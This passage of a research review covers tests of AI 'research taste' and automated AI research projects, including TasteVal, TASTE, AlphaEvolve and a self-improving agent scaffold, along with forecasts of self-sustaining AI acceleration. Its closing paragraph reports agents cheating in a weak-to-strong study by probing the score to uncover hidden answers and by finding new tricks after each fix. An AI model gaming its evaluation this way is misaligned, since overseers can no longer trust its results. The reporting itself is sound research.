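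The error falls by only about 0.05 a year. If the trend continues, models will cover 90 per cent of the distance around October 2030. This slow improvement suggests that better prediction isn't the main reason the compute multiplier began to grow so quickly in December 2025. Other skills may matter more, such as having better ideas to test or recognising a good result.

### More thinking between experiments

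Whitfill and Wu's company data did not settle whether thinking can replace experiment compute. TasteVal allows a more direct test because it limits GPU hours but not thinking.

Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum, so thinking more took it from clearly worse than the experts to slightly better. Jaffe and Sherburn then required it to produce at least 200,000 tokens of reasoning and other output before it could wait idly for a running experiment to finish.

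On the six tasks used for this comparison, the change made Opus 5.0 about 1.38 times as efficient, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain. The model used the time much as a careful researcher would, searching the literature more widely, writing down numerical predictions before seeing the results, and deciding in advance what would make it stop an experiment.

The extra thinking raised the total cost by 53 per cent, or very roughly $140 a run. A 1.38-fold gain makes 40 GPU hours equivalent to 55, and the additional 15 hours would have cost only about $38, so on a single GPU the extra thinking cost more than the compute it replaced. If the gain carried over to experiments that each use 100 GPUs, the same thinking would replace about $3,800 worth of compute, but nobody has tested that.

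### One agent for both jobs

Separating the Researcher from the Coder might understate a model's judgement, since a researcher who never sees the code may miss clues in it. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks. Its multiplier was 0.80 working alone and 0.84 as the Researcher with a separate Coder. The second is 1.05 times the first, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.67, so the test could have missed a difference of a third but not a very large one.

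The single agent did about three times as many training runs as the team of systems but scored its work half as often, and it was slightly more likely to mistake noise for progress. It cost about $101 a run in AI fees, against $190 for the team. Splitting the work among systems therefore seems to be a fair way to measure taste, but a company that wanted the results would have no reason to do it.

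### Hiding the score

To see how much models rely on a clear measure of success, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks so that the Researcher knew a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it. They also removed its access to the data it would normally use to check its progress.

The multiplier fell by more than half for both models, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could still see their scores and would probably have done worse without them, so 0.54 understates how Opus 5.0 compares with people who can't see their scores.

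Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data was. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score badly. Opus 5.0 evidently had better judgement about what to measure, but the two models lost similar shares of their efficiency, so the experiment gives no evidence that models are catching up faster or slower on problems of this kind.

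Work outside TasteVal also suggests that models find it hard to design a measure of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests of abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People judged the models' work in both cases, whereas TasteVal checks choices against experimental results. Models might therefore be better than METR's staff could recognise, but the simpler explanation is that they are still weak where nobody can quickly check the answer.

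### Small scale and fast feedback

Because TasteVal's experiments are small and quick to score, a Researcher can act, see the outcome and correct itself more than twenty times in a run. At a company training large models, a researcher might wait weeks for a single result and have to coordinate with colleagues. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their own tasks on 16 features that make real work messy and found an average of 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for METR's original time horizon tasks. They note that the features missing from TasteVal are among the most important in research at the largest companies.

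They also found that models had improved mainly by tuning and adapting known methods, and that none of the submissions they classified contained an invented component. The trend could slow if further gains require deeper ideas.

The test may also understate what AI models can do or how fast they could improve. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to find the software set-up that would get the most out of each model, and an agent with an expert's budget could do far more than one that spends $282. AI companies may not yet train their models specifically for experimental taste, and could speed up the trend by doing so. The test also covers only experiments run one after another. Judgement about large batches of parallel experiments might be improving faster, though no one has measured it.

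These points affect the level and the trend differently. If large-scale research is twice as hard for models as TasteVal, every multiplier is too high by the same factor, but the doubling time is still three months. The forecasts below depend mainly on the trend, so they need only the weaker assumption that taste improves as quickly in large-scale research as on one GPU.

### Effect on two forecasts

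Both forecasts measure progress in general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index (interval 3.1 to 8.8). Before that, each doubling took 15.7 points.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining when each index point increases research effort by about 15 per cent, and that each point currently increases it by about 9 per cent. In their calculation, a more capable model gets more research out of each unit of inference compute. Experimental taste adds a second effect by getting more out of each unit of experiment compute. A doubling every 4.6 points makes experiment compute about 15 per cent more effective per point.

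That figure can't simply replace the 9 per cent, because it applies only to the part of research spending that goes on experiments directed by AI. If experiments take half the budget, better taste adds about 7.5 per cent per point, and better AI researchers have to supply the other half of what the loop needs. How much they supply depends on the return to researcher quality. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the loop sustains itself when this return is above about 0.21, for almost any division of spending between experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return at 0.15 to 0.3, so most of their range is above that threshold.

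If human salaries still take a third of research spending, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and never once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of the total. A third is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about that share of the cost of training models. So even very fast improvement in experimental taste would not be enough at a company that still depended heavily on human researchers. The calculation also assumes that the gains from the two routes don't overlap.

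The AI Futures Model is more sensitive to the new figure because it models research taste separately. Kokotajlo's August estimates implied that taste doubles about every 8 points on the index. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this with 4.6 points, which raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 per cent. The model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of reaching it before 2030 rose from 46 to 69 per cent.

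A rough calculation shows why the model's results change so much. With Lifland's December values for everything else, Kokotajlo's taste exponent was about 0.38, slightly above the threshold of 0.315 at which taste alone accelerates progress. Replacing 8 points with 4.6 multiplies the exponent by 1.7, to about 0.66. After full automation, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 79 per cent as long as the one before.

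The same calculation with the trend from before GPT-5.2 gives an exponent of about 0.19, well below the threshold. The forecast therefore depends on assuming that the last year's trend will continue. The measured interval also includes Kokotajlo's original estimate of 8 points, so the new data support a faster takeoff without ruling out his earlier forecast.

Jaffe and Sherburn call the substitution a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that problem selection improves as fast as the skills that TasteVal measures. The test provides no evidence for the second assumption, because its designers chose all eight problems. If problem selection is improving more slowly than those skills, 88 per cent is an upper bound.

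## Tests of idea generation and of choosing what to pursue

TasteVal begins after somebody has picked the problem, and every choice in it leads to an experiment that shows how good the choice was. Most decisions about what to pursue are never checked this way. A researcher with ten ideas and time for two doesn't learn how the other eight would have turned out. To test this kind of judgement, researchers need another standard for judging a model's choices. They have tried hindsight, expert opinion, benchmark results, citations and the work that a field went on to publish.

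### Choosing the next step

Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the session back. Claude models then saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

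The 64 per cent win rate doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. If a model and a researcher are equally good and the quality of their choices varies at random, the model will win 75 per cent of comparisons with the worse half of the researcher's choices and 25 per cent of comparisons with the better half. Anthropic also tried 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong, and the models won only about 20 per cent of those. On this crude picture, a model slightly worse than the researchers would get win rates of 64 and 20 per cent.

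The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative because both models faced the same moments. With 129 moments, though, each figure could be off by 8 or 9 points by chance. The comparison is also uneven, because the judge knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, whereas nobody had tried the model's suggestion. The check on strong moves at least rules out a judge that always prefers Claude's suggestions.

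Anthropic considers the measure relevant because day-to-day research is largely a chain of such decisions. But these decisions are about how to work on a problem the researcher had already chosen, in this case explaining the crash.

### Agreeing with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests an earlier decision, judging whether a research proposal is any good before work on it starts. The proposals concern AI safety, where progress often has no clear measure, so an experienced safety researcher's preference counts as the right answer.

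Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The model has to say which one that researcher preferred.

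The best model, Fable 5, got 60 per cent right. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, and every other model fell within that range. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would get 77 per cent, based on scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who set the answer. Several models released after Fable 5, including Kimi K3 and Opus 5, scored near chance.

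The 77 per cent applies only to pairs where one expert saw a large difference. Baig et al. found that, across all the preferences researchers gave before any discussion, their colleagues agreed with them 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion. So for most pairs of proposals, experts had no shared preference for a model to match.

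The recorded discussions help explain why. In 23 per cent of cases the researchers made different predictions, for example about how widely a technique would work. An experiment could settle some of those disagreements, but not the further 21 per cent of cases in which they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. In 17 per cent one of them had misread the proposal.

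Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE can't show that the experts' favourites would have led to better research. A model with better judgement than these ten experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. But some of the models' errors are clear whether or not the experts chose well. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, although the instructions told them not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, though this was tested on only 18 pairs. Thinking longer raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48 to 60 per cent, but no other model gained consistently from it.

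*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses peer review as its source of expert opinion. It contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and uses the reviewers' soundness scores as the right answers. This gives a much larger test, but the reviewers scored finished papers, so a low score may reflect poor execution of a good plan. Soundness scores also don't measure whether an idea is worth pursuing.

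In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) made the cleanest attempt to separate the choice of question from the design of the study. For *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, they asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited paper by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach more about something important if nobody yet knew the answer.

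GPT-4 won on design only 9 per cent of the time. From January 2026, almost every new frontier model from OpenAI and Anthropic beat Snyder's papers on design, but most still lost on the research question. We would expect this pattern if models' experimental taste is ahead of their problem selection.

But the human graders, who were PhD candidates, didn't consistently agree with each other about the quality of the questions. Hall and Myers wonder whether quality is a meaningful concept for questions in their field, and whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. The models also faced a hard comparison on questions, because Snyder's came from the best-known work of a long career and each model wrote only 15 proposals. The disagreement may matter less in machine learning, where a problem can eventually prove worthwhile by leading to a better model.

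### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two ideas with the same goal and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. The answers could be checked against measured results instead of opinions. The researchers expected that language models could beat human experts, since a model can read far more papers than a person can. But the strongest models they tried without special training, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding relevant papers.

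Training seems to help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a large set of such comparisons, with right answers taken from public leaderboards of the best scores on each benchmark. After training on them, models that are cheap to run matched or beat frontier models. A company could use a predictor like this to reward AI agents for proposing promising ideas, or to narrow a list of ideas before using compute on experiments. The researchers hadn't yet measured whether it improves choices in practice, and their data cover only language processing.

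Models in these tests can also have much more information than a researcher deciding whether to start something new. In TasteVal's forecasting test, the best recent models got about halfway from a naive guess to a perfect forecast, but they could see the earlier experiments from the same run.

Leaderboards include few failed ideas because people rarely publish them. A predictor trained on leaderboards therefore learns to tell good ideas from slightly better ones. Recognizing ideas that won't work at all may be a more useful skill, but the predictor has few examples to learn it from.

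### Citations and what the field did next

Citations cover a wider range of research than leaderboards, because a paper can be influential without holding a record. *TastyBench* ranks 38 papers from early 2024, all on training language models to reason, by citations per month over their first 15 months. Models then compared pairs of these papers, using short descriptions that left out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at reproducing the ranking. The developers concluded that these models lacked superhuman research taste, but they suspect that citations are a flawed measure of it.

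A model may also remember which papers became famous. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by drawing most of its questions from after the models' training data ends. The tasks include picking the most cited paper from a group, predicting which papers win awards and forecasting benchmark records. The award questions cover 197 earlier cases and 122 later ones, so a model that does much better on the earlier cases is probably remembering the winners.

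In these tests, models choose between other people's ideas, whereas *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models come up with the ideas themselves. Zhong and colleagues gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and compared the models' more than 90,000 proposals with work published in the same fields in 2026. The models reached about 26 per cent of the human level at citing the same literature and 18 per cent at matching the ideas. They chose similar tasks and methods to researchers in the field but rarely the same concrete plans. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the right directions but struggle to turn them into specific approaches.

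The scoring probably understates the models' ability. People who published early in 2026 had often started the work in 2025, and had heard about colleagues' unpublished results, which the models could not find in the literature. The scoring would also give no credit to a proposal better than anything the field did.

Models' ideas look narrow compared with those of people who start from the same earlier papers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) sorts both sets by the kind of gap they address and the kind of contribution they offer, and the models' ideas cover a substantially smaller range. Models can still do well in tests that judge ideas one at a time. In a Stanford study described in *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals competitive with those of human experts, although it was less good at evaluating them.

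Suppose any idea, from a person or a model, has a 5 per cent chance of turning out to be important. Twenty unrelated ideas then have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one important one. If the twenty are variations on a single idea, the chance stays near 5 per cent. A reviewer reading one proposal at a time would not see the difference between the two sets, but a laboratory running thousands of copies of one model would. Trammell raised the same worry about copies sharing their biases.

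The right answers mislead in different ways, and the table gives an example of each.

| Right answer | How good judgement can score badly | How poor judgement can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | The model is right and the experts are wrong | The model learns which techniques the experts like |
| Benchmark results | The better idea had a worse implementation | The model favours ideas that win on a benchmark few people care about |
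| Citations | A good paper went unnoticed | The model favours fashionable topics |
| Later publications | The model proposes something the field missed | The model repeats the field's habits |

Baig and colleagues observed the problem with expert opinion when they showed models examples of researchers' earlier preferences. The models often just checked which techniques a given researcher tended to favour.

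### Tuning, combining and inventing

Jaffe and Sherburn directly checked how much of the work in TasteVal was new. They sampled 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, and used Claude Fable 5.0 to search the literature and classify each one. A "tuned" submission follows a known recipe with adjusted settings. A "composed" one combines published parts in a way that no single source does. A "modified" one changes the structure of at least one of those parts, and an "invented" one contains a part that doesn't exist in the literature. In the nine-language project, a Researcher who adjusts the cut-off of a standard quality filter is tuning. Adding a published method for ordering the documents would make the submission composed.

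None of the 540 contained an invented part. Jaffe and Sherburn also found none in about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the best tenth of runs. Most submissions were tuned in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5, and most were composed in the better runs above that. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one in 30 from any earlier model.

The human experts' submissions were similar to the models': 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified, and none was invented. So the analysis gives no evidence that people are more original than models on these tasks, but with only about two dozen human submissions, it can't rule that out. If experts invented something in one attempt out of ten, a sample of that size would still contain no inventions about 8 per cent of the time.

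The tasks may also discourage invention. A new method usually needs a lot of debugging before it beats an old one, and 40 GPU hours don't leave much room for that. The result doesn't show that AI would be equally limited in other fields. Hall and Myers point out that AI has been solving very hard open problems in mathematics at a remarkable rate. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof without a training run, so a new mathematical idea is much easier to test.

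### Whether incremental progress can continue without new ideas

Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow without deeper ideas. This matches the apple-picking model, in which agents that can't reach higher up the tree run out of improvements. If this is right, automating the tuning and combining of known methods gives a one-time gain, and the self-improvement loop then stops until somebody has a new idea.

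Marina Favaro and Jack Clark addressed this objection in June 2026, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They argue that paradigm-shifting ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that in the meantime researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude already does well. They add that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people could set the directions, which they describe as a single-digit percentage of the work, while Claude does the rest.

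The history of the NanoGPT speedrun partly supports them. In METR's analysis, shallow and moderate ideas accounted for nearly nine tenths of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. But that share includes tweaks that only work because of an earlier, deeper idea, such as tuning the settings of Muon, which someone first had to invent.

The effect of automating incremental improvements depends on how much those improvements rely on major ideas. Suppose each major idea allows improvements that together raise efficiency 16-fold, people need four years to find them all, and a new major idea arrives every four years. If AI finds the improvements in one year, the laboratory gets three years ahead but then has to wait for the next idea, so its long-run pace is still 16-fold every four years. The gain would compound only if faster incremental work brought the next major idea sooner.

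Automating coding and experiments might help researchers come up with ideas. More experiments produce more surprising results, some of which lead to new ideas, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to think. But Favaro and Clark's conservative case, in which people keep setting the directions, doesn't by itself show that acceleration compounds. By Amdahl's law, if setting directions is 5 per cent of the work and people do it no faster than before, research becomes at most 20 times faster.

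Favaro and Clark also think taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. The evidence so far is mixed, since models have improved quickly on TasteVal and on Anthropic's own test of next steps but hardly at all on TASTE. They seem to be learning fastest where results come back quickly.

Experiments that take little compute could settle some of the dispute. A training run on the NanoGPT speedrun takes under two minutes, so somebody could remove Muon from the current code, retune it, and see which later improvements still help. If most of them do, incremental work depends less on big ideas than the waiting example assumes. Another experiment would let agents improve one training recipe until their gains flatten out, then add one new idea from a person and see whether the gains resume. It would need a recipe whose later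 improvements are missing from the models' training data, since METR found signs that its agents already knew some of the solutions to the speedrun.

Major ideas come years apart, so data from a few companies won't show for some time whether they are arriving more often.

### The missing test of problem selection

No published test directly measures how well AI chooses problems in AI research. TASTE comes close, but it treats experts' preferences as the correct answers. Citations reflect the choice of problem, but also the quality of the work, the researchers' fame, and luck.

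A direct test would need people or agents to pursue many problems, including ones a good judge would have rejected, and then compare the results with the choices models and experts had made in advance. Cheap agents make part of this affordable. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 in TasteVal cost $282, so six attempts at each of 20 problems would cost about $34,000, less than four human attempts.

Deciding what counts as success is harder. A result from one GPU matters to a company only if it helps the company's next large model, and finding that out may take a full training run. Agents would also fail to solve some of the problems, and those problems would look like bad choices even if a better researcher could have solved them.

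## Research projects run from start to finish by AI agents

Most of the tests so far measure one ability at a time. In a whole project, agents must come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next, and a mistake at any step can spoil the rest. Since 2025, several research groups have published projects in which agents did all of this, though people still made some of the decisions in every one. A project contributes to a feedback loop only if its results make the next AI researcher better, or cheaper or quicker to build.

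### Supervising a stronger model

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small version of this problem, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on this smaller problem. A training method's score is the share it recovers of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would be right 80 per cent of the time after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 70 per cent scores 0.5.

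Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to set a baseline, and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days at the $150 an hour that METR assumes, their labour cost about $17,000, so the agents achieved far more for similar money. But the agents were free to try anything, while the researchers were only tuning known methods.

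The agents had no fixed procedure. They proposed hypotheses, tested them with little compute before starting full training runs, and shared their code and findings on a forum. One of their methods, which scored 0.75, trained the strong model only on examples whose weak labels matched how the model already grouped similar examples internally. Some directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail succeeded, so on this problem relying on human taste would have ruled out good ideas.

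People chose the problem, prepared the data and designed the scoring. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these hints, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and finished at a little under three times the human score, roughly 0.3 below the agents with hints. When Claude instead wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse, because the ideas were too alike and many that sounded sensible didn't work.

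Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, raises the possibility that a large volume of ideas can make up for a lack of research taste. That depends on quick experiments, and each training run in the study took less than two hours.

The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. Wen and colleagues developed them on a task of predicting which of two chat replies is better, then tried the best two on mathematics and coding. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding. With Anthropic's production training system, a method from the study improved Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.5 points, which could be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives its earlier score as 0.78, so the best method may still be untested at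 that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that the gain was small because of how they adapted the method.

The project did not make Claude Opus 4.6 a better researcher. Anthropic chose the problem partly because a general solution might help train agents to judge work that has no clear score, but the methods found so far do not do that.

### Reducing ten alignment failures

Agents that optimise one score on one dataset may find tricks that work nowhere else. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) guarded against this by using several benchmarks for each problem. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known problems in small open models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each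 attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

For each fault, Chen and colleagues scored methods on three to five public benchmarks. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, but in a separate trial with only one benchmark to optimise, they did not generalise. The project's success therefore depended heavily on the benchmarks, which people chose.

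For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

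Another of their experiments gives better evidence about idea generation. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. The human ideas may have added little because agents in both groups had already read a survey of the published work. When the fault to be fixed was agreeing with users, 98 per cent of the agents' methods were variations on one known approach, in which the model learns from its own better answers. On well-studied problems like these, the literature may already contain most of the useful directions.

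Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to a self-improvement loop. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to reduce all ten faults together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65 per cent is the best of many attempts on the same audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for, and the comparison covers only these ten faults.

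Better behaviour doesn't make Opus 4.8 a better researcher, so this gain would not strengthen the self-improvement loop. It could still shorten the cycle, because alignment training is one of the steps between model generations.

### Writing papers for peer review

Much research has no benchmark to optimise, so its quality depends on whether other researchers find it convincing. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that starts from a broad topic and produces a finished paper. It lists possible research directions, drops those too close to published work, writes and runs the code, and drafts the manuscript. An automated reviewer then grades the paper.

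Lu and colleagues submitted three of these papers to a workshop at the ICLR 2025 conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6 and would almost certainly have been accepted, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it as planned. The other two fell short of acceptance. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions. At that rate, at most one of three typical papers would be accepted about 22 per cent of the time, so the sample is too small to compare the system with ordinary workshop authors. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32 per cent.

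The AI Scientist had more freedom to choose its own question than the agents in the two alignment projects, since people gave it only the theme of the workshop. But Lu and colleagues picked the most promising outputs at every stage. They chose the final three papers for relevance, working code and correct formatting, and edited none of them. They point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with many others, at a higher total cost. Someone would still have had to pick out the good papers from that larger set.

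The automated reviewer isn't ready to choose a system's papers, because it would keep many weak ones. Its decisions matched the conference's about as well as human reviewers' decisions match each other. But it accepted about half of the recent papers that the conference had rejected, whereas human reviewers in an earlier study accepted 17 per cent of rejected papers.

Common faults in the papers included naive ideas, incorrect code and invented citations. Quality rose steadily with newer models and more compute per paper. The version Lu and colleagues describe used 2025 models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, so a system with current models would probably do better.

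Comparisons of such systems tend to leave out the choice of problem. *The more you automate, the less you see*, a critique of autonomous AI scientists, compares seven of them on four stages: generating hypotheses, running experiments, writing papers and reviewing them. Only the first version of The AI Scientist covers all four. The comparison has no stage for deciding which field or question is worth studying.

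### Making Gemini cheaper to train and run

Google's AlphaEvolve has improved the training of the models that power it. A person chooses what to improve and supplies a starting program, along with a second program that automatically scores any solution. Gemini models then propose changes to the code, the scoring program tests them, and the models build on the better versions (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

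AlphaEvolve made one kernel used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The kernel therefore took up only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. In the growth models, a gain of this kind produces a spurt that stalls unless AI can move on to other parts of the computation.

A 1 per cent gain is also small beside the normal pace of progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, it grows by 1 per cent about every three days. But AlphaEvolve saved engineers' time as well. According to the white paper, it replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the engineering time at weeks. Either way, engineers had time to optimise kernels they would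 otherwise have left alone.

AlphaEvolve also made savings elsewhere. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 per cent of the computing resources across Google's data centres. Another change sped up a kernel for attention, the central computation in a transformer, by 32 per cent when running a widely used model. Running models more efficiently can feed a self-improvement loop directly, because the same hardware can then run more AI researchers. A simplified circuit for a future Google chip matters less, because ordinary chip-design software independently found the same saving. According to Google DeepMind's anniversary update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company had deployed AlphaEvolve's algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure by May 2026.

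Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve gets better results with better models, so a more capable Gemini should find more improvements. The link from those improvements back to a more capable Gemini is weaker. A faster kernel runs the same computation in less time, so it leads to a better Gemini only if Google uses the saved compute for more training or experiments.

### Rewriting the research agent

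Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, tried to improve an agent's research ability directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, AIDE². An inner agent works on tasks such as training a model to reach a target or designing a better algorithm for a puzzle, with a fixed dollar budget for each. An outer agent reads the inner agent's code and past scores, then proposes a rewrite. If the new version scores higher on hidden data, the outer agent edits that version next.

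The loop was narrow because only the scaffold changed. The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7 throughout, and neither model was updated during the run. People chose the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a rewrite.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which raised the best score, taking it from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The run had started from a stripped-down version of an older agent, so about three fifths of the gain only brought it level with the human-built agent. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks that played no part in the run. One involved improving a weather-forecasting program, a kind of task the outer agent had never used to choose between versions.

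The improvements mostly removed waste. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put the full history of its attempts into every prompt. The final version chooses among five styles of solution at each step, and every five steps it also reworks its best solution in a different style. It gives the model a short summary of recent attempts instead of the full history. On two of the four benchmarks, this made its prompts about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for trying things. Prompts can't keep shrinking by that much, so this looks like a one-time gain.

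Weco's human-built agent also remained the outer agent throughout, so the improved agents did none of the rewriting. The successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign that they were speeding up. There was little reason to expect them to, since the same agent did all the rewriting.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test" of whether an improved agent is better at improving agents than its predecessor. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for 50 steps and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Both started with the step-47 agent as the one to improve. The average final scores were 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The step-47 agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but Srikanth and colleagues call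 the test inconclusive because they ran each only three times.

The original run also ended near 0.78. Changes to the scaffold may stop raising the score at about that level if the model stays the same, although three runs could have ended at similar scores by coincidence. A company that could also retrain the model would have more room to improve, but each round would take much longer.

### What a fixed score hides

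| Project | What people decided | Measure of success | Did the AI doing the research improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Problem, data, score, starting hints | Share of the performance gap recovered | No |
| Ten alignment failures | Faults, benchmarks, rules for methods | Share of the gap to a perfect score closed | No, but Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 |
| The AI Scientist | Theme, which outputs to keep | Reviewers' scores | No |
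| AlphaEvolve | Which code to improve, how to score it | Running time, computing power saved | It became slightly cheaper to train and run |
| AIDE² | Tasks, budgets, the agent doing the rewriting | Average score on hidden data | The scaffold improved, the model did not |

In four of the five projects, the agents came up with ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and acted on the results well enough to beat a human baseline or improve code that experts had already tuned. Each of these four projects had a score that a computer could calculate. Only Weco tested whether an improved agent speeds up the next round of improvement, and it found no clear difference. The projects are good evidence that agents can do the work between choosing a problem and judging whether the result is worth having, but they leave open whether agents could also do those two steps without people.

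Judging the results took more human work than the final scores suggest. People had to catch the agents cheating in the weak-to-strong study, although Anthropic described setting the direction as people's only meaningful role. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden answers. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

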